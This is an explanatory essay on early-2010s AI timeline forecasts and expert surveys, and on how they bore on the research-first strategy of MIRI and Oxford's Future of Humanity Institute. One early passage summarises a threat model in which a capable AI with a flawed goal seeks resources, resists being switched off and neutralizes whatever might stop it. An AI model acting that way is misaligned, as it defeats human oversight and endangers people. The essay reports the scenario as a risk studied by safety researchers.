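# How long AI timelines supported the research-first strategy of the early 2010s

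## What was the research-first strategy, and why did it need a belief about time?

An AI timeline is an expectation of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level, most often human level, which is roughly the ability to do nearly everything a human mind can do. In the early 2010s, timelines were important to a small group of writers who thought that machines more intelligent than people might cause human extinction. Most of them worked at the Singularity Institute in California or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They focused on safety research, which studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend, and did not first try to halt or slow the field of AI. They wanted the results ready before anyone built human-level AI, so this research-first strategy could work only if enough time remained.

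### Two small institutes and the danger they saw

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated mission in those years was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to tax filings cited in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. So the founders meant to build such an AI themselves. By 2010 the mission statement had shifted toward theory and fostering a community of researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011, was running the institute by that November, and he wrote much of what it published about strategy over the next three years.

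In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) explained the change mainly as a way to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought its annual conference, but also mentioned a shift toward technical research. In its strategy for the year, published in April, MIRI (2013) gave up rationality training and most public outreach to focus on research, with priority on mathematics. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute then put out about as much public research on Friendly AI, its name for a stably self-improving AI with humane values, as in all its earlier years combined. The increase looks large partly because MIRI had published little before.

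The Oxford institute came to AI more gradually. Philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its early work was largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009 and found the chapter on AI "getting out of hand". That chapter grew into *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Meanwhile, the institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on AI safety. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

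AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that these two places did almost all the AI safety work of 2014 on a combined $1.75 million. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports 604 full-time-equivalent researchers in technical safety alone. With so few people at work in 2014, a year of research produced little, so the number of years left mattered more.

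Their fear had two parts. The first was an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good had put forward in 1965. Once machines can design machines, each improvement helps to produce the next, and AI may go quickly from human level to far beyond it. The second part concerned the AI's goals. Dewey (2014), in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, described how a catastrophe could happen without malice. Someone accidentally misuses a system that is extremely good at inference and planning, for instance by giving it a goal that leaves out something people care about. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more intelligence and no one switching the system off, so a strong planner will tend to seek all three. The side effects are then global, as the system spreads its infrastructure and neutralizes whatever might stop it. Dewey added that over many uses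 such an accident becomes likely, even if any single use is fairly safe.

Nobody knew how to write down a goal that would hold up under this sort of pressure. Engineers also couldn't count on learning by trial and error, since the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. The research therefore had to be done before advanced AI was built, so the argument depended on how much time remained.

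### Differential intellectual progress

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon called this remedy differential intellectual progress in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They defined it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". The idea broadened Bostrom's earlier proposal, differential technological development, to include science and philosophy. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capabilities, so that people would develop safe superhuman AI before superhuman AI of an arbitrary kind. Muehlhauser used the same passage in *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a chapter of his 2013 ebook *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, where it ends with the warning that "we may not get a second chance".

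Safety research could be finished before AI arrived either by speeding up the research or by delaying AI. These writers mostly thought delay was infeasible. Muehlhauser believed AI would arrive as long as science continued, and he thought the one regime he pictured halting science, a stable global totalitarianism, was unlikely. Long timelines were one of several reasons for the strategy. For example, in an October 2013 conversation published by the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser said that technical work had to start because no one else would start it.

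Muehlhauser described safety research and capabilities research as being in a race, and he thought capabilities research was winning and pulling ahead. He called this an oversimplification, and one important thing it leaves out is that the two have different finishing lines. Suppose safety research has an amount of work $W_s$ left and completes $r_s$ of it a year, while AI developers have $W_c$ left and complete $r_c$ a year. Safety research finishes first if $W_s/r_s$ is smaller than $W_c/r_c$. That can happen even when AI developers work much faster, provided they have much more work left. Believing in long timelines means believing that $W_c/r_c$, the number of years AI developers need to finish, is large.

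The 2012 aim implicitly required researchers to finish the necessary safety work (on date $S$) before someone built dangerous AI (on date $A$). The strategy also required whoever built the AI to use the results, which is a separate problem. MIRI kept open one possible answer to that problem, since its 2013 mission statement still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human system itself "as necessary".

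$S$ was hard to estimate because it was unclear what finishing would involve. Muehlhauser's chapter gives examples of the open problems. One is how an AI that considers rewriting its own decision procedure can be sure that the rewrite is an improvement. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an AI that reasons by proof has trouble showing that a successor that reasons in the same way is reliable. Another problem arises when an AI revises its picture of what the world is made of. If its goal refers to objects that the new picture no longer contains, it is unclear what the goal now means. A third problem is how to get from what people want, or say they want, to a goal worth giving to a machine.

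MIRI sorted such problems into mathematical ones, which could be stated precisely, and philosophical ones, which it thought were still too confusing for anyone to state. It hoped that the philosophical problems would become mathematical ones over time. A sound estimate of $S$ would have had to include the philosophical problems, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate how many years a problem needs before knowing what the problem is.

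There was a little evidence about speed. MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants and led to a new probabilistic logic that partly gets around a classic limit on what a formal language can express about its own truth. MIRI called the week surprisingly productive. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) took the progress since then as a demonstration that MIRI's research agenda was "highly tractable", and reported that MIRI did not feel it had exhausted what more researchers could achieve. This is decent evidence that researchers could make progress on the problems, but almost no evidence about how many problems were left, and $S$ depends on both.

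### Medians, distributions and the bet

The date of dangerous AI, $A$, was also uncertain, and a single year expresses that uncertainty poorly. People usually summarize a forecast by its median date, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. (For a group, it is the middle answer among the members.) A full distribution gives the probability of arrival in every period, including the early ones, which a median doesn't show.

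A forecaster in 2012 might have given 2040 as the median date for AI's arrival and a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2022, close to what AI experts gave in a survey of 2012–13. Both figures belong to a single probability distribution, though people sometimes hear them as conflicting predictions. The forecaster gives a 10% chance to the first ten years, 40% to the next eighteen, and 50% to AI arriving after 2040, perhaps much later, or never. The forecaster even considers AI relatively unlikely to arrive in the early years. If the chance of arrival had been the same in every year that AI had not yet come, a median of 2040 would have implied about a 22% chance by 2022.

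Vaguer statements were common but not much use for planning. The draft of the 2012 chapter concluded that there was "a significant probability that AI will be created this century". A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* thought this could be improved and asked for a probability density function, which would show how the probability was spread across dates. A research program that needs thirty years would have ample time if AI arrived in 2095 but no chance of finishing if it arrived in 2020, and "this century" covers both dates. MIRI listed "AI timelines agnosticism" among the assumptions behind its strategic research, but agnosticism that can guide action is also a probability distribution, only a very wide one.

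With a distribution for each date, the strategy becomes a bet whose odds one can at least write down. If the two dates are independent, the chance that safety research finishes in time is

$$P(S<A)=\sum_t P(A=t)\,P(S<t).$$

For each year in which AI might arrive, the formula multiplies the chance that it arrives then by the chance that the safety work is already done, and then adds up the results. The table does this for the forecaster above. The chances that the safety work is done are made up to show how the sum works.

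| When dangerous AI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Chance that safety research is ready | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2023–2040 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| After 2040 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | | 52.5% |

Most of the chance of success comes from the bottom row. If the median stays at 2040 but some probability moves earlier, so that AI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 25% chance of arriving between then and 2040, the total chance of success falls to just under 49%. A median alone is therefore not enough to judge the strategy.

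It is generous to assume that $S$ and $A$ are independent, because a discovery about how minds reason could serve both safety and capability, so work that brings $S$ closer could bring $A$ closer too. The Singularity Institute worried about this. Yudkowsky and a few collaborators worked on technical problems of self-improving AI from 2005 to 2007 and published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up AI without matching progress on safety.

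The formula gives the chance of success, but a funder would want to know how much an extra year of research adds to that chance. Extra research changes the outcome only if it moves $S$ from after $A$ to before it. If AI comes in five years and the problems need thirty, the research fails with or without the funder's money. If AI comes in two centuries, later researchers with better tools will probably do the work anyway. The case for starting in 2012 was strongest if a good share of the probability fell between these extremes, so timelines could weaken the case by being too long as well as too short.

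Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pressed the first of these worries in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute. In the text that GiveWell published, Tallinn granted that there was an "unknown gap" before anyone might need such work. Karnofsky replied that this gap was the problem, because the work seemed to him like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use, or before anybody had built a computer. Tallinn answered that he put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he thought like a patient with a terminal disease, who does not wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure.

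This argument is persuasive about the stakes, since wasted research is a much smaller loss than extinction. But it only addresses the risk of starting too early. AI could also arrive while the mathematics was still at the workshop stage, and how likely that seemed depended on when these writers expected AI.

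## When did the early AI risk writers expect human-level AI?

These writers had no common timeline. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky's median date was about 2035, while his colleague Carl Shulman's was about 2080. Others in or near the two institutes expected AI in the 2020s or declined to name a date. They also forecast different things. Some meant an AI that can do most of what people do, some an intelligence explosion, and one a working computer copy of a human brain.

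### Dates from computing power

Nick Bostrom made one of the earliest detailed arguments in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated that the human brain performs roughly $10^{17}$ operations a second, based on about $10^{11}$ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry about 100 signals a second, and five bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated $10^{14}$ by comparing the retina with computer programs that do a similar job. If supercomputers doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months, they would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

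Bostrom proposed creating the software by copying the brain's learning rules. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about these rules in fifteen years, by about 2012. He expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI.

In a postscript of March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. His 2003 article *When Machines Outsmart Humans* argued only that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear within the next half century". A list of past predictions that came up on LessWrong, the forum where many of these writers argued, treated his case as a forecast and gave his date as 2004, the earliest year in his hardware estimate.

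Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. Shane Legg was then a neuroscience and machine learning researcher in London, and he co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year. He expected the fastest computers to reach $10^{20}$ operations a second before 2030, so he thought computing power would no longer be the obstacle.

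The algorithms were harder to predict. Neuroscientists were finding that the brain learns from reward by methods that machine-learning researchers already used, and leading experts told Legg that they would understand this part of the brain within ten years. The cortex was a harder problem, and he doubted that neuroscience would help much with it soon. He guessed that machine learning would produce something able to do the cortex's job within the decade.

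Shulman objected in the comments that equally able people with similar knowledge made very different predictions, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be 90% confident. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed all three of theoretical neuroscience, AI design and the growth of computing. He said the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, but admitted they were probably a biased sample.

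The objection applies more to the width of Legg's interval than to its centre, because he could have kept 2025 as the most likely year and still put much more probability after 2036. He has stayed close to his early date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his odds for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

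### Yudkowsky and Shulman, forty-five years apart

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distrusted forecasts based on hardware and used Moravec as his example. In a 1988 book, Moravec had calculated how powerful a supercomputer would have to be to equal the brain. Engineers built one that powerful in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but no human-level AI followed. Yudkowsky argued that even if AI depended mostly on hardware, nobody knew how much hardware it needed, and "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number". He concluded that neither he nor anyone else knew which decade AI would arrive in.

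Yudkowsky still had a probability distribution, and its median was decades earlier than Shulman's. An earlier version of the report put his median at about 2035 and Shulman's at about 2080, while the September 2013 version gives only the 45-year gap. Both men had very broad intervals, but Yudkowsky still found the discrepancy "too large to ignore".

In January 2013, Shulman, who had worked with the Singularity Institute for years, gave his estimate in the comments under *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)*, a post by ahartell. Another commenter had mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in 2045. Shulman put his own median near the end of the century for when it would become technically feasible to build an AI that can do almost anything a human can, provided that no catastrophe stopped progress first. He called the estimate neither stable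 nor solid, and said he would change it a lot after hearing from people with strong records in technological forecasting. When Yudkowsky later asked him in person for an exact median, Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

Shulman's main argument compared the time AI still needed with the time already spent on it. Researchers had worked on AI for sixty years or more while computers became exponentially cheaper, so past progress came from better hardware as well as better software. He asked whether the field was even halfway to human level, supposing it could keep up this pace.

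If progress is constant, the share of the distance to human-level AI that researchers had covered by 2013 implies an arrival date. If they had covered half of it in sixty years, they would need another sixty and arrive in about 2073. A date of 2083 implies that they had covered 46% by 2013, and a date of 2035 implies 73%. Nobody could measure the distance, and progress need not be steady, but anyone who expected human-level AI by 2035 had to think either that the field was most of the way there or that it would speed up.

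Shulman doubted that it would speed up, and he had several reasons:

- **Hardware.** Chipmakers had made computers faster largely by shrinking the features on their chips, and those features would reach the size of atoms in ten to twenty years. Engineers would then need new materials, designs and cooling. Shulman thought the trend might well fail at that point, though it wouldn't have surprised him if it went on for a while.
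- **Software.** In games, speech, vision and navigation, big innovations did not seem to come much faster than they used to. By extrapolation, AI was decades from human performance on many tasks, including tasks much easier than general intelligence.
- **Progress estimates.** The economist Robin Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human level, and Shulman took the answers as further evidence of slow progress. He noted that Hanson had not yet covered the subfields that were moving fastest.
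- **Smarter researchers.** Genetic engineering might eventually produce people who were better at AI research. Shulman allowed ten to twenty years to develop the methods, ten more for wide use and another twenty for the children to reach their productive prime. That is forty to fifty years even on what he called a fast path, so most of the benefit would come in the last quarter of the century.

Yudkowsky called this date "enormously optimistic", since it left so much time to prepare, and said that he would change his priorities if he believed it. To show why he didn't, he imagined learning that AI had arrived in 2120 without any great catastrophe along the way. He listed what the news would make him believe:

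- Rogue biotechnology had not been a danger after all, and the world had avoided economic collapse and nuclear war.
- Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, had almost stopped by 2023–2033.
- Academic AI research had stagnated.
- The machine-learning methods that stock traders were developing had also hit a plateau, stayed secret or never become general.
- Nanotechnology had disappointed its enthusiasts, perhaps because nobody had solved protein folding.
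- The world economy had slowed, universities had become worse than he thought, and fewer talented people had gone into technology.
- Regulation had held back biotechnology indefinitely.
- Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Oxford institute, had been wrong about nearly everything to do with copying brains into computers.

A commenter asked why all of these had to be true together. Another explained that they didn't, because the news would make each item more probable, but AI could be late even if some of them were false. Yudkowsky found the stagnation of academic AI and the regulation of biotechnology fairly easy to believe. He had also chosen 2120, which was 37 years after Shulman's median of 2083. Someone with a broad distribution centred on 2083 would give 2120 a good deal of probability, so Yudkowsky's surprise at that date is weak evidence about whether 2083 was too late.

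Shulman replied that much of the list was unsurprising. The limit of atomic size, he said, was due on just the schedule Yudkowsky had described, and nanotechnology enthusiasts had been too optimistic so far. He said the supposed economic stagnation was mostly compounding growth at a slower rate, and rich countries' populations were shrinking. He asked Yudkowsky how much of the remaining distance to human-level AI the field had covered between 2002 and 2012, and how much in the decade before.

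Yudkowsky and Shulman disagreed mainly about what to expect by default. Yudkowsky thought AI would take a century only if several technologies stalled, whereas Shulman thought it would take about that long with ordinary, slowing progress. They were also estimating slightly different things, since Yudkowsky's date was for an intelligence explosion and Shulman's was for when human-level AI would become feasible. That difference can hardly explain the forty-five-year gap between their estimates, because Yudkowsky expected the explosion to come soon after human-level AI, if not before it.

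Shulman gave more reasons that an outsider could check than Yudkowsky did. When a reader of the report asked whether the 2035 date came from a calculation, Yudkowsky did not offer one. He suggested removing the dates and called trying to time the intelligence explosion "a huge distraction", though he granted that the probability distribution was important.

Another commenter, Joshua Fox, was puzzled by the disagreement because he had assumed that the institute's core researchers had long ago "Aumannated". The word is a joking reference to Robert Aumann's theorem, which implies that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky answered that he had not heard the 2083 figure before and that it was outside the range he thought they shared. Shulman remembered discussing timelines like this with colleagues the year before. If the institute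 had derived its strategy from an agreed date, its founder would presumably have known that a close colleague's date was almost 50 years later than his own.

### Copying a brain

Sandberg's work on whole brain emulation came up on both sides of the argument. Emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. This could produce human-level machine intelligence without anyone first understanding intelligence, so machine intelligence is unlikely to arrive later than emulation. Yudkowsky expected emulation before 2100 and counted this against Shulman's median. Shulman pointed to a talk in which Sandberg had presented a simulation of when emulation might arrive. It gave a wide spread of dates centred around 2075, close to Shulman's median.

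Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later wrote the simulation up with somewhat earlier dates. The method is to draw uncertain quantities at random, work out the arrival date they imply, and repeat this 100,000 times. Emulation needs three things: enough computing power at a price some project can pay, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. It arrives when the last of the three does:

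$$T_{\text{emulation}}=\max(T_{\text{hardware}},\,T_{\text{scanning}},\,T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

Sandberg assumed that serious work on brain scanning would start within the next thirty years and take about a decade. He gave the neuroscience a much wider spread, and let the computing budget vary from a million to a billion dollars. If emulation ever arrives, his median date is 2064, with a 25% chance by 2053 and a 75% chance by 2080. The chance that it arrives before 2040 is 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the scenarios.

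The 50% chance of emulation by 2064 assumes that emulation eventually arrives. In 20% of the scenarios computers never become good enough, so the overall chance is 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080. With an older set of data on computing costs, the median arrival date is earlier, at 2059, but this excludes the 51% of scenarios in which emulation never arrives. Sandberg warned against reading these failure rates as serious estimates.

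Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the model assumes the cost of computing will soon hit a floor and stay there. Sandberg agreed that this was pessimistic and tried a version without the floor in an appendix. He also described the model as in many ways a combination of his own guesses. The model helps show how those guesses fit together, but it gives Shulman's date only modest support, because a different researcher's guesses could have moved the curve by decades.

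Kaj Sotala, who had also written for the institute, thought brain research might bring AI before 2100 by another path, though he gave no more precise date. Scientists had built implants that replaced parts of the hippocampus and cerebellum in rats. If such implants became routine in medicine, researchers could use their recordings of nearby brain activity to work out how the brain's algorithms operate.

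### Writers who would not name a year

In their 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought it wrong to be 90% confident that AI would arrive this century and equally wrong to be 90% confident that it would not. This leaves anything from a 10% to a 90% chance by 2100. In *When will AI be created?*, Muehlhauser (2013) similarly thought that anyone who was confident that AI would arrive within thirty years, or that it would take more than a hundred, was "pretending to know too much". The blogger Singularity Utopia (2013) quoted the passage the next day and confidently replied that human-level AI would arrive by 2045.

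Muehlhauser's limits are wide enough to include both Yudkowsky's and Shulman's medians, but they exclude the estimate of Legg, who was more than 90% sure of AI by 2036. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a later summary of the article, reports Muehlhauser's view that informed estimates ranged from a few decades to a thousand years, and that different time scales had different implications for policy. He did not say how he distributed his own probability within that range.

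Stuart Armstrong, at the Oxford institute, told a journalist that AI was likely in the next "five to 80 years". He gave a 90% chance that it would come within two centuries, and added that someone could find the right algorithm tomorrow. He deliberately gave a wide range because he thought other people's predictions of dates had no solid grounds.

By 2014 Bostrom had moved toward this kind of caution. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he reported the expert survey of 2012–13, which gave median dates of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence and 2075 for a 90% chance. The survey defined "human-level" as able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. He wrote that these figures "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". He thought there was more than a 10% chance that no such machine would exist by 2075, or even by 2100, assuming that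 science continued without major disruption.

Bostrom thought the experts left too little room for a very late arrival, and he based this on the field's record. Sceptics had often been wrong about what machines would never do, and chess had turned out to need only a fairly simple program. But the more typical mistake among AI researchers was to underestimate how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world, and to overrate their own favourite methods. Bostrom did not give a median, and someone could share his objection while still thinking 2040 about right for the 50% date. His upper limit on the probability of human-level AI this century, a little under 90%, is almost the same as Muehlhauser and Salamon's.

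### How long was "long"?

In 2013, Yudkowsky's median of 2035 was 22 years away and Shulman's median of 2083 was 70 years away. If safety research needed thirty years, and AI had the same chance of arriving each year until it came, the research would have had a 39% chance of finishing first on Yudkowsky's median and a 74% chance on Shulman's. Neither man claimed that his distribution had this shape, but the gap between their medians was clearly large enough to change the strategy's odds of success.

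"Long timelines" describes Shulman's view well but Yudkowsky's rather badly. Yudkowsky, who founded the institute pursuing the research-first strategy, had a median estimate five years earlier than that of the surveyed experts and ten years earlier than Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

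## What did expert surveys say, and how much weight could they bear?

Vincent Müller, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran the main survey of these years with Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. The experts' median date of 2040 came from that survey. The dates in the smaller polls of the time ranged from 2035 to well beyond 2100.

### The Müller and Bostrom survey

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited 549 people from four groups to take a survey and received 170 replies. In November 2012 they wrote to people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organized. Many of the attendees were theorists who doubted claims of easy progress. In December they surveyed attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for both AI with broad,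 human-like abilities and the small field that tries to build it directly. They had organized one of these conferences and hosted the other. In spring 2013 they added the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, mostly senior technical researchers.

Müller and Bostrom avoided familiar terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "singularity", which might have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, for a machine that could match a "typical human" in "most human professions". They told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and asked them to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

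| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, 10% chance | Median, 50% chance | Median, 90% chance | Mean, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
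| All four groups | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The combined median for a 50% chance was 2040, although three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The fourth group, from the AGI conferences, had a median of 2040, which was therefore the earliest the combined median could be. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the date as 2040–2050, which describes the four groups better than 2040 alone.

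Some published tables give 2040 for the most-cited authors as well. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists their three medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075 and credits the figures to Bostrom's 2014 book, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* has the same row. Those are the medians for all four groups combined, so someone probably copied the wrong line. The correct figure for the most-cited authors is 2050, which another result in Müller and Bostrom's paper confirms. They later persuaded two more of these authors to answer, and reported that the two authors' 50% dates fell 47 years before the group's mean and 25 years before its median. The mean was 2072, which puts the new dates at 2025, and 2025 is 25 years before the median only if the median was 2050.

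For the combined sample, the mean of the 50% dates was 2081, four decades after the median. Respondents could choose very late years but none before 2012. A single answer of 3000 would have raised the mean by about six years while barely moving the median. The median is the better guide to a typical opinion, though it doesn't show how late the late answers were.

Neither average includes the people who ticked "never", who made up 1.2% of respondents for the 10% question, 4.1% for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question. Leaving them out hardly affects the 50% date, but it matters for the 90% date, which excludes 28 people. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the 90% median to about the 60th percentile of the remaining answers, which is probably some way after 2075.

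These figures may undercount the sceptics. On an earlier question about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about thirty people, chose the option that no method would ever contribute. Only seven people then ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, so at least twenty of the thirty must have named a year or left that question blank.

Müller and Bostrom also asked what would happen after HLMI, the part these writers feared. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty years. The thirty-year median was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most-cited authors. If the most-cited authors were right, safety researchers had an even chance of getting another thirty years after HLMI arrived. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that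 HLMI's overall effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

### Smaller polls with other definitions

The experts at Dartmouth College in 2006 were much less optimistic. They had gathered for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched AI as a field, and the organizers polled them with wireless voting devices. One question was about the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Müller and Bostrom obtained these unpublished results.

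Part of this pessimism probably came from the wording, since "every other aspect" of human intelligence is far more than most jobs require. The same day, the organizers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Only 14% said never, and 46% expected it within fifty years.

Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that all had thought about AGI before and 17 were doing AI research, though six were still doctoral students. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2020, 2040 and 2075 as their median dates, at the three probabilities, for a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human. The median date for a 50% chance of Nobel-quality research was 2045.

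The respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first. One thought Nobel-quality science was easier than the Turing test, because a machine sitting the test would have to hide its superior abilities. Goertzel and his co-authors thought their results broadly agreed with the Dartmouth poll, since both showed that many informed people expected human-level AI around mid-century. That is hard to accept, because 82% of the Dartmouth voters had said it would come after 2056 or never.

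In January 2011 the Oxford institute polled attendees at its own conference on machine intelligence, and 35 people, about 41%, responded. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) used a stricter definition than the later HLMI, asking about a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The middle half of the answers for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, and two people thought such a machine would never be possible.

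Alexander Kruel interviewed experts by letter for LessWrong in 2011 and 2012, and their median date for a 50% chance of AI was the earliest in these polls. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 interviewees, of whom twenty gave all three dates, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and told people to assume favourable politics and economics. Both choices would make the dates earlier. But his definition was arguably the most relevant for people worried about an intelligence explosion, because a machine with those four skills could do AI research long before it could do most human jobs.

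Robin Hanson asked about the past instead. Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and at a 2012 conference on probability in AI he asked a few others with twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time. As Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, reports, they roughly agreed with his own guess that it had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities, without noticeable acceleration. If a field covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same speed, the time it still needs is

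$$T=20\times\frac{1-f}{f}\ \text{years}.$$

This gives 180 more years at 10% and 380 at 5%. Hanson concluded more loosely that at least a century probably remained.

The result depends heavily on small differences between rough guesses. In October 2013 Hanson added two of the faster-moving subfields that Shulman had found missing. Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years, which at that pace leaves only 80 more. Boi Faltings said that constraint-satisfaction programs were already better than humans at the start of those twenty years.

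The assumption of constant speed also began to look doubtful. By 2016, people in robotics, language and data analysis were telling Hanson that their subfields had sped up in the last few years. A larger survey asked similar questions that year, and the same extrapolation gave 36 years for all respondents but 142 for those with at least twenty years in their subfield, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*.

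### Which way the weaknesses pushed the dates

AGI enthusiasts supplied 42% of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, far more than their share of the AI field. Someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to make a career of building it, so a poll of AGI researchers will lean early even if everyone answers honestly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compared public predictions and found that the median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the gap between the AGI group and the most-cited authors was ten years.

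Bias may not explain all of this gap, since people who work on general intelligence may also know more about it. Still, mainstream researchers did give later dates in a survey that included more of them. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used the same definition to survey 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and found a median of 2061.

The low response rate probably also pushed the dates earlier. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to fill in the form and called it biased and "a waste of time". Others who shared his view may have deleted the email. The invitation to the most-cited authors mentioned the title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, which gave anyone who found the idea of superintelligence silly a reason to stop reading.

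Müller and Bostrom checked whether people who had not replied held different views by pressing 28 of them for answers. Three responded, including two from the group of most-cited authors, who both gave earlier dates than that group's average. The check therefore produced no evidence that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers could hardly have provided any, and they came from the people most willing to cooperate. If 15 of the 29 most-cited authors who originally replied gave 2050 or an earlier year, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 86%, depending on what the other 71 thought.

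More than two-thirds of the respondents had attended a conference that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. This surely helped the response rate, but its effect on the dates they gave is less clear. People who choose to attend a conference on the impacts of AGI probably expect AGI sooner than most, and some may have wanted to give their hosts a serious answer instead of "never". But the Thessaloniki group also knew Müller, and its median was eight years later than the AGI group's. Respondents' existing beliefs about AI therefore seem to have affected their answers more than their ties to the organizers did.

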